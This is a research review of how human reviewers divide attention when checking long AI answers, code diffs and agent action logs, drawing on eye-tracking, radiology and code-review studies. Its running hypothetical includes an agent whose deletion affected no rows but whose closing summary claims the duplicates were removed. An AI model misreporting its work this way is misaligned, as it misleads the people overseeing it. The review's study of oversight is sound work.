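# How human reviewers allocate attention when checking long AI outputs and agent action logs

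## What reviewers check and how their attention is measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The person may be a lawyer reading a memo that a chatbot drafted, a programmer approving code, or an operator checking what an automated assistant did overnight. Much of this output is too long to read carefully in full, so reviewers choose, deliberately or not, which parts to focus on. Researchers study where reviewers look, which errors they catch and how sure they feel afterwards. These often don't match, so researchers who measure only one learn little about the others.

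### Three kinds of output

A long written answer is continuous prose, usually from a large language model (LLM), a system trained to produce text. Suppose a landlord asks about the rules for ending a tenancy and gets a 3,000-word answer that is well organised and mostly right. One sentence gives the notice period as thirty days when the law requires sixty, but it looks just like the sentences around it.

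A diff shows the lines that a code change adds and removes. An AI coding tool might speed up a page of customer records by changing 400 lines across twelve files, and one of the removed lines might have verified that the user had permission to see the record. The page loads faster and the tests pass. A silent defect is an error like this one, which leaves the output looking finished and passes the checks provided.

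An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, searching or calling other software. Its action log (also called a trace or trajectory) records the steps, the tool calls, their results and the agent's stated reasons. Suppose an agent is asked to remove duplicates from a mailing list. At step 112 of 180, the deletion command returns "0 rows affected", but the agent still reports in its closing summary that it removed the duplicates. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell that the command deleted nothing.

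Rough arithmetic shows why people skip. In *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026) had 42 English speakers read sentences of about 11.7 words. Each sentence took 3.7 seconds on average, or about 190 words a minute. This is only a rough guide, because the sentences were easy and the type was very large. At that pace, the landlord needs sixteen minutes and a 50,000-word action log takes over four hours, without checking any facts. Code is probably slower to read. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking study of code review, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) allowed up to ten minutes for each Python file of about 77 lines. At the same rate, the allowance for a 1,000-line diff would be more than two hours.

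Trying to read everything may be the wrong goal. Experts in medical imaging tend to look at less of an image as they improve. In one study cited by Wu and Wolfe (2019) in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue in CT scans, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules, the small spots that may be cancer. It is much less clear that reviewers of AI work have learned where errors turn up, as radiologists have with nodules.

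### Instruments and their limits

Laboratory eye trackers are the most precise way to measure where people look. The device shines near-infrared light at the eye, a camera tracks the cornea's reflection relative to the centre of the pupil, and software converts their relative position into a point on the screen. The resulting data show a series of fixations, which are pauses on one spot when the eye takes in most visual information, joined by quick jumps called saccades. Researchers usually divide the screen into areas of interest, such as a function or a panel, and add up the dwell time, the total time the eye rests within each. Serrano-Carot and colleagues calculate that an error of half a degree places the recorded position about 1.4 letters from the true one in ordinary type, normally still on the right word.

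What counts as a fixation depends on software settings, which vary. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give a minimum of about 99 milliseconds as an example, while Khojah and colleagues require more than 200, so fixation counts from different laboratories can't be compared directly. Interpreting the fixations is a bigger problem. According to Brunyé and colleagues, many fixations on one region can reflect how much it stands out, how informative it is or how hard it is to process. A reviewer who fixates repeatedly on line 40 of a diff could equally have found the bug or be struggling to understand the line.

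The study by Khojah and colleagues shows that conclusions about reviewers' attention can depend heavily on how it is measured. They had 32 software practitioners review human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as LLM-generated. The label increased total fixation time, by up to 60% on a more complex passage, but saccades stayed about the same length. The researchers treat short saccades as a sign of close, line-by-line inspection. Many participants nonetheless described their review of the labelled code as more thorough. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so the study does not show whether the extra looking time helped reviewers catch more errors.

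Webcams let researchers study gaze outside the laboratory, but with much less precision. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* explains that WebGazer, the most widely used webcam tool in behavioural research, finds the pupils in ordinary video and estimates the point of gaze with a model that it calibrates on mouse clicks. Its developers reported an average error of 4.17 degrees. Serrano-Carot and colleagues calculate that this is more than twelve letters in 20-point type, which makes it very hard to tell which word someone is reading. In *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026) found larger mean errors of roughly 10 to 14 degrees. Even under their standard settings, the average error was about 7.6 centimetres, a quarter of the width of the laptop screen. They tested 20 people on one laptop with the 2016 version of the software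 and did not hold heads still, so these errors may be near the high end.

Newer webcam software is more accurate but still distorts measures of reading. Serrano-Carot and colleagues recorded the same readers with a laboratory tracker and with a webcam running a more accurate commercial system. The webcam data showed fewer and longer fixations. In those data, readers also appeared to skip more than half of certain target words on first reading, compared with about a fifth in the laboratory tracker's data. A second experiment on a laptop, with text on only two well-separated lines, narrowed the gap to 22–25% with the webcam against 14–17% with the laboratory tracker. Webcam studies can support claims about which half of a screen drew attention, but a claim that reviewers never looked at a particular word or line needs better equipment.

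Mouse movements are cheaper still to record, but how closely they match gaze depends on the length of the text. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) logged mouse position and webcam gaze about every tenth of a second while online workers read LLM answers. Mouse and gaze were only weakly correlated on short answers but strongly correlated on medium and long ones, where readers had to move the mouse to the text box to scroll. Some of that correlation may come from the gaze tracker, WebGazer, which recalibrates itself on the assumption that people look where they move the mouse. Recalibration can't explain all of it, though, because it would also have produced a strong correlation on short answers. Data quality is also a concern, since the team removed 24 of its 83 workers, partly because they wrote weak summaries of what they had read.

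Most review tools automatically record clicks and scroll positions. A record that the reviewer expanded step 112 shows that the step appeared on screen, but not that the reviewer looked at it. Time on task is a cruder measure, because ten minutes on a diff may include eight minutes of email. It works best as an upper limit on how long the reviewer spent reading. Someone who approves a 3,000-word answer after forty seconds, for example, has not read it.

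### Looking is not the same as seeing

Eye tracking can show where reviewers looked, but not whether they took in what was there. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and the last case contained a picture of a gorilla. Twenty of them failed to notice it, although they spent nearly six seconds on the slices that contained it and their eyes rested on the gorilla itself for 329 milliseconds on average. A gorilla is an odd stand-in for a tumour, as the authors acknowledge, but the result still shows that people can look directly at something without noticing it. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* discusses the possibility that people sometimes perceive the most likely state of the world instead of the unlikely one in front of them. This could also explain why readers miss typos.

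People also take in some information from places they never fixate, so a missing fixation doesn't prove that a reviewer missed something. Radiologists who saw a chest X-ray for only 200 milliseconds, too short to look around, still classified about 70% of cases correctly. The useful field, the area around the point of gaze where people can pick up the information they need, varies with the task. One estimate put it at 3.5 degrees for spotting faint lung nodules, and it is narrow for reading letters. Any figure for the share of a document that someone "covered" therefore assumes a size for that field. Wu and Wolfe trust comparisons more, such as a finding that people looked at more of the image under one condition than under another.

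Asking reviewers where they looked does not help much in measuring their attention. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe recount, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A reviewer who says "I went through the whole log" may sincerely be describing what a sensible person would have done rather than what they did.

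### Four ways to miss an error

The standard way of sorting missed targets comes from radiology. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules and divided the misses into three types. In a search error, the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule. In a recognition error, they landed on it briefly and moved on. In a decision error, they stayed on it or came back to it, but the clinician still did not report it. According to Brunyé and colleagues, the eyes counted as landing on a nodule if they fixated within 2.8 degrees of it, and a threshold of 600 milliseconds separated recognition errors from decision errors. About 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

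Those shares do not hold for other material. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on three-dimensional scans, reports that readers made almost no search errors when they watched a simulated flight through the colon, and that decision errors made up a fairly small share of errors in lung CT. The 600-millisecond cut-off is also questionable. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* argues that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off may put misses in the wrong class. But the finding that people often miss things they have looked at does not depend on the cut-off. In work covered by *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, readers had looked at 65% of the nodules they missed for more than a second.

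AI output needs one more category, because an X-ray film shows everything at once and an action log does not. A reviewer can miss an error in four ways:

- The reviewer never opens the part that contains it, such as a collapsed step or the ninth file in a diff.
- The part is on the screen, but the reviewer's eyes do not go to the error.
- The reviewer looks at the error and does not notice that anything is wrong.
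- The reviewer notices something wrong and lets it through, perhaps after explaining it away or because raising it would hold up a release.

The first two together make up what radiologists call a search error. The last corresponds only loosely to a decision error, since a reader may also look at something for a long time because they are puzzled, without ever suspecting a mistake.

### The chain, with numbers

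Each stage can happen only if the one before it did, so the chance of catching an error is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(caught) = P(opened) × P(looked at, if opened) × P(recognised, if looked at) × P(acted on, if recognised)

The lung CT study mentioned earlier gives real values for part of this. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the scans contained 157 nodules. At the low end of the range for recognition, 100 nodules fell within the area a radiologist searched, and the radiologist reported 47 of them, or about 30% of all nodules (0.64 × 0.47). At the high end, 124 fell within the searched area and 103 were reported, or about 66% of all nodules. Most of the gap comes from the share of nodules within the searched area that were reported.

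As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers of an action log open the step containing an error 40% of the time, look at the error in 80% of those cases, recognise it in half of the cases where they look, and act on 90% of the errors they recognise. They would catch 144 of every 1,000 errors, since 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.144.

| Stage | Probability (invented) | Errors lost here, per 1,000 | Share caught if this stage improves by 10 points | Share caught if this stage is perfect |
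|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 0.40 | 600 | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| Looked at | 0.80 | 80 | 16.2% | 18.0% |
| Recognised | 0.50 | 160 | 17.3% | 28.8% |
| Acted on | 0.90 | 16 | 16.0% | 16.0% |

Adding ten percentage points helps most at the stage with the lowest probability, which here is opening, because moving a stage from p to p + 0.1 multiplies the share of errors caught by (p + 0.1)/p. The column of losses understates the importance of the later stages. Recognition loses only 160 errors because 680 have already been lost by then, and perfecting it would double the share caught. However, ten points may be far harder to gain in recognition than in opening.

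Time spent on one stage also leaves less for the others. Suppose the interface forces reviewers to open twice as many steps without giving them more time, and the chance of looking at the error falls to 0.5 and the chance of recognising it to 0.4. The chance of catching the error is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 again. Reviewers would look twice as diligent in the click record but would catch the same number of errors.

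### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe the outcome of a review. The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer reports. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer reports as errors. Both depend on what counts as an item (a claim, a line of code, a step in a log), so a study has to define an item before counting.

Accuracy, the share of all items that the reviewer judges correctly, reflects both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, but it can be badly misleading when errors are few. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 steps contain an error. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right about 980 steps, which gives an accuracy of 98% and a catch rate of zero. A second reviewer catches 14 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 correct steps, which gives a catch rate of 70%, a false alarm rate of 5% and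 an accuracy of 94.5%. The reviewer who checked nothing has the higher accuracy, and this advantage grows as prevalence, the share of items that contain an error, falls.

The catch rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who flags every step catches every error, but the flags are useless. Smaller shifts in willingness to flag happen in practice. In research that Brunyé and colleagues describe, radiologists who had found one lung nodule were no worse at detecting others, but their willingness to report them changed. If a new review tool raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, its users may simply have become more willing to flag steps.

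## How salience, effort and the goal of the review direct attention

A reviewer with ten minutes to check a 180-step action log will look at only some parts of it. Which parts depends on how much they stand out and how much effort they take to reach, and also on where the reviewer expects new information and which errors the reviewer thinks matter. Researchers studied the effects of the display mainly with cockpits and dials, and tested the effect of goals on people checking text and code. These studies used instruments or human writing, so applying their results to AI output is an inference.

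### The SEEV model

The SEEV model predicts how likely a person is to look at a given area of interest. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed it in the early 2000s, and its name comes from its four terms:

- Salience is how strongly the area stands out from its background.
- Effort is the work of getting there, which for a pilot means moving the eyes and head.
- Expectancy is how often the person expects something to change or happen there.
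- Value is how much the person thinks it matters to catch what happens there, or what it would cost to miss it.

Attention rises with salience, expectancy and value, and falls with effort. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, class salience and effort as bottom-up influences, which come from the display, and expectancy and value as top-down ones, which come from the person's knowledge of the task. A simple additive version looks like this:

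attraction = s·S − f·E + x·X + v·V

The capital letters are one area's scores for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the lowercase letters are the weights on those scores. Dividing an area's attraction by the total for all areas gives a rough prediction of its share of a person's gaze.

The model has done well in aviation. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared its predictions with where pilots looked in a realistic automated 747 cockpit and found a correlation of 0.85. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built it into MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates human operators, to direct the simulated person's attention. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) set out to test an extended version against miss rates from 25 studies in which pilots overlooked unexpected events that mattered for safety. But the 0.85 correlation describes how pilots divide their looking among areas on average, so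 it doesn't show that the model can predict whether a particular pilot will see a particular warning.

Expectancy and value are easy to confuse in the data. Eisma and colleagues describe an early study in which Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked during landings and used the number of fixations per second on an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked at certain instruments more often because the pointers moved faster. Fitts's team had not recorded the pointers' movements, so nobody could check. Usage data from a review tool can be ambiguous in the same way. Reviewers may keep returning to a panel that updates while an agent runs because they consider it important or only because it keeps changing.

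### Four panels, with invented scores

Suppose a reviewer is checking the earlier agent that was supposed to remove duplicates from a mailing list. The review screen has four panels: the final answer (the cleaned list), the agent's summary of what it did, a collapsed list of its 180 steps, and a strip of screenshots. The deletion that affected no rows appears only in the step list. The scores below run from 0 to 3, all weights are 1, and value reflects what the reviewer believes before starting.

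| Panel | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attraction | Share of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 44% |
| Summary | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 28% |
| Step list | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11% |
| Screenshots | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 17% |

The step list has the most new information but gets the least attention, because it is dull to look at and tedious to open, and this reviewer considers it routine. Eleven per cent of a ten-minute review is 67 seconds, or just over a third of a second per step, which is enough for one or two fixations on each.

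A manager could improve this by telling the reviewer to confirm that every database command did what the summary claims, which might raise the value of the step list from 1 to 3. Or a designer could show the steps already expanded, which might cut the effort from 3 to 1. In the additive version, either change alone raises the step list to 20%.

That equality depends on adding the terms. Multiplying expectancy and value is at least as plausible, since a panel where nothing ever happens is not worth watching, however important an event there would be. With S − E + X·V and the same scores, the step list starts at 6%, and the instruction raises it to 30% but the easier access only to 16%. Using the model to choose between training reviewers and redesigning the screen therefore requires knowing how the terms combine, which these invented scores can't show.

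Effort also includes more in this example than it does in a cockpit. A pilot turns the eyes to reach an instrument, but a reviewer may have to click, scroll and wait. The most similar dial experiments are Fleetwood's, which Eisma and colleagues summarise. In one manipulation, participants who wanted to see another dial had to wait for it to appear, and the delay changed how long they looked at each dial on average. Each of his three experiments had only five participants.

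### How often to look at an instrument

SEEV grew out of older, narrower work on how often a supervisor should look at each of several instruments. *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom Systems* (Senders, 1964) started from the fact that the eyes can fixate on only one place at a time. An operator therefore has to sample the instruments in turn, and some need sampling more often than others.

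Senders used a theorem from signal processing to work out how often an operator should look at each instrument. If you sample a wave fewer than two times per cycle, you can't tell a fast wave from a slow one. The operator should therefore look at an instrument at least 2W times a second, where W is its bandwidth, the highest frequency in its signal. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 hertz needs a look about once a second, and one with a bandwidth of 0.03 hertz needs a look about every seventeen seconds. An operator who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks.

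The result of Senders's first test was close to the rule. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They looked at each dial 0.05 + 2.44W times per second. When five high-school students watched six dials, including two very slow ones, the relation was still almost perfectly linear but much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. By that formula, they looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the rule requires and at the fastest about half as often. Senders thought they might be forgetting where the slow pointers had been and checking them again.

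Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got nearly the same line. They also varied the layout. When the two fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, the slope was 1.00, so looks followed bandwidth fairly closely. The slope fell to 0.44 when the dials that needed frequent looks were farthest apart. In that layout, the slowest dial was in the middle, and students looked at it about every four seconds instead of every eight.

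The layout had a much smaller effect on how many crossings students caught than on where they looked. They pressed the key for 53% of crossings in the easiest layout and 48% in the hardest. Their ratings of how hard their eyes were working barely changed, from 6.9 to 7.2 out of 10.

### When the next look depends on the last one

An operator who sees a pointer close to its threshold has reason to check it again soon, but a fixed schedule doesn't allow for this. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, proposed a model in which the next look depends on the bandwidth and the pointer's position at the last look. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, use computer simulations to examine this model and Senders's simpler ones. The replication supports the idea of conditional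 looking, since students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away.

Carbonell's version adds the harm a miss would cause. Looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, and the risk on an unwatched instrument grows with time. The best policy is to look at the instrument for which the probability that the pointer will cross the threshold, multiplied by the harm if it does, is currently highest.

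*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for choosing how long to wait between looks. Before looking, the supervisor estimates how much the new information will probably improve the next decision, then chooses the interval with the greatest overall benefit. The same reasoning applies loosely to a single step in a log. Suppose a reviewer thinks a step has a 2% chance of containing an error, would recognise half of such errors, and would need two hours to repair a missed one. Opening the step saves 1.2 minutes on average (0.02 × 0.5 × 120), so it is worth opening if it takes half a minute to read. If the chance of error is 0.2%, opening the step saves only about seven seconds and is not worthwhile.

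People don't follow such optimal strategies especially well, even in laboratory tasks. Sheridan and Rouse had people predict the output of a randomly driven system and compared their choices with the optimal strategy. Participants tended not to choose long prediction intervals, even when the optimal strategy called for them.

### Seeing movement out of the corner of the eye

Senders spaced his dials so that people could not read them with peripheral vision, and he assumed that his participants had learned how busy each dial was. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested this assumption with 33 students. In half the trials, the students could see only a circle that moved with their gaze and was slightly larger than one dial. The rest of the display was blank.

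With the circle, the relation between bandwidth and looking mostly disappeared. Its slope fell from 0.47 with a full view to 0.095, and the students caught 31% of crossings instead of 47%. They also pressed the key wrongly about half as often, so part of the drop in catches may reflect greater caution. With the full view, the students had been looking at fast pointers because they could see them moving in their peripheral vision, so much of what looked like learned expectancy was salience.

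Despite this result, people may still be able to learn where events happen. Each trial lasted only one minute and used a different layout, yet the students' looking became somewhat better matched to bandwidth within each trial. The researchers think that hours of practice on one fixed layout might make people less dependent on peripheral cues.

The result is still worrying for anyone who reviews action logs. Nothing moves in a finished log, and a collapsed step is as invisible as a dial outside the circle. "0 rows affected" in grey type won't draw the eye of a reviewer who is looking elsewhere on the screen. Reviewers therefore have to rely on expectations about where errors occur, which the students in the blanked-out condition had barely begun to form.

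### Why logs are not dials

The instrument models are a sensible guide for someone watching an agent run live, with several panels changing at once, but they fit a finished answer or log much less well.

The most basic difference is that a dial keeps changing and a finished log does not. An operator has to keep checking the dial, while a reviewer goes back to a step in the log because they forgot it or now understand it differently. Bandwidth has no literal meaning for a log. The closest equivalent is probably how much of a passage the reviewer could not have guessed, which can't be measured as a frequency.

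The pointer on a gauge also moves continuously, so it gives some warning when it is near the threshold. An agent can fail without warning. Its first 111 steps may be flawless, with no hint that the deletion at step 112 will affect nothing. Models in which the reviewer chooses where to look next based on the last look lose most of their advantage when neighbouring steps reveal so little about each other.

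Recognizing an error is an even bigger problem. Each dial had a dashed line at the threshold, so a student who looked at the right moment could see the pointer cross it. A legal memo has no such mark to show where it is wrong. A reviewer can read "thirty days" with full attention and still need to look up the statute to check it. Senders's rule covers only looking in the right place, which is the middle of the chain of probabilities given earlier.

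The experiments also treated all six dials as equally important, but a wrong deletion is worse than a clumsy sentence in the summary. Carbonell's and Sheridan's models can account for unequal consequences, but someone has to specify how bad each outcome is and how probable. Senders's participants had at least ten hours of training to learn these values for their six dials. A reviewer who misses a silent defect may never find out, and after a hundred uneventful reviews could reasonably conclude that the step list never contains defects.

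Finally, Sheridan assumes that the supervisor resets the controls after each look. Someone reviewing an agent's work the next morning may find an error they can no longer correct, such as a mistaken email the agent has already sent.

### Reading for sense and reading for mistakes

Value in the SEEV model depends on what the person is trying to do, so changing the task should change where they look and for how long. With text, the obvious comparison is between reading to understand and reading to find mistakes.

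*One page of text*, a study of regular reading, thorough reading, skimming and spell checking, separates early measures of eye movements from late ones. Early measures, such as the length of the first fixation on a word, reflect largely unconscious processing. Earlier studies found that first fixations are longer on rare words and shorter on predictable ones. Late measures, such as total reading time, rise when people reread or engage more with the text. Two passes over an answer could therefore differ mainly in rereading, which an eye tracker would miss if it recorded only first fixations.

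Research on the effect of predictability goes back to two experiments by Ehrlich and Rayner, described in the review *Prediction in reading*. In one experiment, they put the same word into two contexts, only one of which made it easy to predict. In the other, they put two different words into the same context. Using both designs matters because readers may look only briefly at a word because it is short or common, and comparing the same word in two contexts rules out that explanation.

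The evidence is mixed on whether errors are harder to catch in predictable text, such as fluent AI prose. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* reviews experiments in which people got to know a text before proofreading it. In two of the studies, people who had already read the passage proofread it faster and more accurately. Another found that familiarity made errors harder to catch. Its researchers suspected that the materials explained the difference, since they had tested people on separate sentences and the earlier work had used whole essays. How people get to know a text may matter too. In other studies, typing a passage out beforehand helped people notice misspellings, but writing their own essay from its contents did not.

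All of this concerns human-written passages, and much of it is about spelling, which is a minor problem in language model output. A misspelled word is visibly wrong, but "thirty days" is spelled correctly, fits the sentence and is about as predictable as "sixty days", so a reader could proofread the landlord's answer perfectly and still leave the error in. Telling someone to "check this carefully" may well get them to proofread, but whether they also check the facts probably depends on how specific the request is.

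### Telling reviewers to look for security faults

Code review allows a cleaner test of specific requests, because researchers can plant a fault and see who reports it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a human-written change of 160 lines of Java that handled user registration. The change contained two security faults. It wrote users' email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

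The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. The first got no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security and got a definition of a vulnerability. The third and fourth got the same instruction plus a checklist. One group's list had 22 items adapted from a well-known industry guide, and the other's had seven items, all relevant to this change. Both lists had items pointing to the planted faults, and the review tool warned people who left items unanswered.

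| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security faults | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

A few sentences of instruction had a very large effect. Across the two faults combined, developers caught 12% without the instruction and 54% with it, about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made developers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio.

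The study detected no benefit from the checklists. Groups of around 40 are too small to rule out a benefit of ten or even twenty points, so the checklists may still have helped. But they clearly helped far less than the instruction itself, even when the list was short and came close to identifying the faults. Of the 76 developers who had a checklist, 32 thought it had helped.

The developers' explanations for their misses suggest why. Among those who missed the logged passwords and had no security instruction, the most common explanation was concentrating on something else (nine mentions), followed by overlooking the code (six) and not knowing enough (four). Among those who got the instruction without a checklist, only one mentioned concentrating on something else, but six still said they had overlooked the code and four that they lacked the knowledge. For the weak scrambling method, MD5,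 lack of knowledge was the main reason in both groups. Directing attention to a flaw doesn't help a reviewer who thinks the code is fine. One developer with a checklist considered MD5 during the review and decided that it was a good choice.

The developers gave these explanations just after learning what they had missed, and people are poor at reporting their own attention. The study didn't track eye movements, so it can't distinguish developers who never looked at the line from those who looked but didn't recognise the fault. The sample is also somewhat self-selected, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment did not finish it.

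The more serious gap is that the researchers planted only security faults and deliberately removed other problems from the code, so the experiment could not show whether developers hunting for security faults would overlook a wrong calculation. Real instructions carry that risk. A reviewer told to make sure the agent stayed inside its permissions might do that very well and never notice that the agent deleted no duplicates.

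### Seeing another reviewer's comment

An earlier reviewer's comment also sets a goal, even though it isn't meant as an instruction. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether such comments help people find similar bugs and whether they distract from different ones. Their experiment complements the security study because it measures errors outside the suggested goal.

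In one experiment, 85 developers each reviewed one of two human-written Java changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Half the developers saw a comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type, and the others saw no comments. The experiment compared how many developers in each group found the second bug of that type and how many found the bug of the other type.

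In the first change, the comment concerned a missing value that would crash the program. Developers often don't check for this kind of bug, because they assume that whoever calls the function has already checked. With the comment, 13 of 21 reviewers (62%) found the other missing-value bug, compared with 2 of 17 (12%) without it. In the second change, the comment concerned a mistake in the program's logic for an unusual case, which reviewers look for anyway. With the comment, 10 of 22 reviewers (45%) found the matching bug, compared with 8 of 25 (32%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

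So a comment helps most when it raises something the reviewer would not have considered. This fits the security result, where 46% of the developers told to look for security faults found the logged passwords, compared with 3% of a separate group who were not told. In SEEV terms, the comment and the instruction probably both raise the value of looking for a type of error from near zero, so they help less with errors that reviewers already care about.

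People also felt more influenced than the catch rates suggest. In the second change, the comment had no clear effect on how many developers found the matching bug, but half of those who saw the comment and found the bug said it had influenced them extremely.

Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as helpful reminders and do not stop people finding other bugs. Results from the second change support the claim about other bugs reasonably well, as 13 of 22 reviewers (59%) found the odd bug with the comment and 16 of 25 (64%) found it without. Results from the first change support it less well, as 14 of 21 (67%) found the odd bug with the comment and 14 of 17 (82%) found it without. This difference isn't statistically significant, but the plausible range for the odds ratio, 0.09 to 2.00, includes anything from severe distraction to a substantial benefit. The researchers argue that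 even a much larger sample with the same proportions would show only a trivial effect, but a fall from 82% to 67% would not seem trivial to a team that depends on the review.

If the fall is real, the comment raises detection of missing-value bugs by 50 percentage points and lowers detection of the other type by about 16. Reviewers would then catch fewer bugs in total if the other type were more than about three times as common, which it might well be in most code because programs can go wrong in so many ways. The same trade-off would apply to an instruction that focuses a reviewer of AI work on one kind of error.

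## Where readers look in a long written answer

Most people read a chatbot's answer without being told to look for a particular kind of error. Two recent studies tracked people's eyes in roughly this situation, one with webcams and one with a laboratory tracker. Both asked readers to say which answers they preferred rather than to find mistakes, so the results describe ordinary reading. There is less direct evidence about checking, and most of it comes from short texts.

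### Gaze on chatbot answers

Chang and colleagues built a dataset called IFLLM from crowd workers' conversations with language models. Workers chose topics from a list of Wikipedia titles that the team expected them to recognize but not know well. They asked at least three questions about each topic, spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation and rated every answer. In some tasks they saw one answer at a time and compared it with the previous one, and in others they saw answers from two models side by side and chose between them.

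The paper reports the same total of 1,336 tasks for the original 83 workers (641 tasks with single answers and 695 with pairs) and for the 59 who passed the quality checks. The exclusions removed 9.4% of tasks, so the 59 may have completed closer to 1,210. Before the exclusions, 27 of the 83 workers had completed 80% of the tasks, so the averages mostly describe the busiest workers.

On average, workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and reread parts of them. In longer answers, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved on slowly.

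This could happen even if people read long and short answers the same way, because they may spend a fixed time on each. At the 190 words a minute estimated earlier, a worker who spends thirty seconds per answer could read a 60-word answer one and a half times, but only the first third of a 300-word one. The effort of scrolling could also matter, since long answers overflowed their box. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

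Layout also seemed to change where people looked. With two answers side by side, workers looked mostly at the opening words of the right-hand answer. On the left, they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the following lines. They also read the left answer faster. Chang and colleagues conclude that the layout redirects attention, which is plausible, but the webcam tool may have contributed to the pattern. The end of the left answer's first line and the start of the right answer are both near the middle of the screen, and when the tool's estimates of gaze are uncertain, they may fall too close to the middle. The result about early and late text is more reliable because it doesn't depend on locating gaze within a line.

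Individual workers differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, quickly or slowly, then paused to rate the answer or type the next question. Others read to a certain point, then went back to earlier text. Some barely read the answer, although the team had screened workers partly on how much of the text they viewed.

Reviewers may well be more likely to miss errors near the end of a long answer, since they can't catch an error in a paragraph they never reach. But these workers weren't looking for errors, and a person checking the landlord's answer might skim the introduction and slow down at the notice periods. A proper test would put the same error early in the answer for half the reviewers and late for the other half, then compare how many in each group catch it.

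### Why the mouse follows the eyes in longer answers

The mouse followed the gaze closely only in longer answers, where workers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll. After that, they may hardly have needed to move the mouse, because scrolling brings new text under the pointer and in front of the eyes at the same time. Chang and colleagues recorded which character was under the pointer, so even a still pointer appears to advance through the answer as the text scrolls. A strong correlation therefore shows that mouse and gaze moved down the answer together, but not that the pointer was on the word the worker was reading.

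Mouse data still helped predict which of two answers a worker preferred. The team's statistical model was right 64% of the time with both mouse and gaze data, 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time. One useful clue was how far the worker had read, since people tended to finish answers they liked.

### Preferred and rejected answers

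*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory eye tracker with 24 participants. Each participant judged pairs of answers to 30 prompts, reading and rating one answer, then the other, before choosing between them. The answers averaged only 58 words, so the study can't show how people read a long one.

Humans may have written many of the answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues call them LLM-generated, but also describe their source, a public collection called OASST1, as human-generated. One answer they reproduce misspells "Wikipedia" and contains the phrase "An digital assistant", errors that look much more like a hurried volunteer's than a language model's.

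Participants spent more time per word on rejected answers, fixated on the words more often, and had longer first fixations on each word. "Rejected" refers to the labels in the original collection, not the participants' own choices. The differences were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. If they are roughly normally distributed, the rejected answer took more time per word in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

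People may have spent more time per word on rejected answers because those answers were harder to follow or contained mistakes that made them pause. Word length doesn't explain the difference, because the rejected answers had shorter words, which people normally read faster. Another possibility is that preferred answers had more words, so people who spent about the same time on every answer spent more time per word on the rejected ones.

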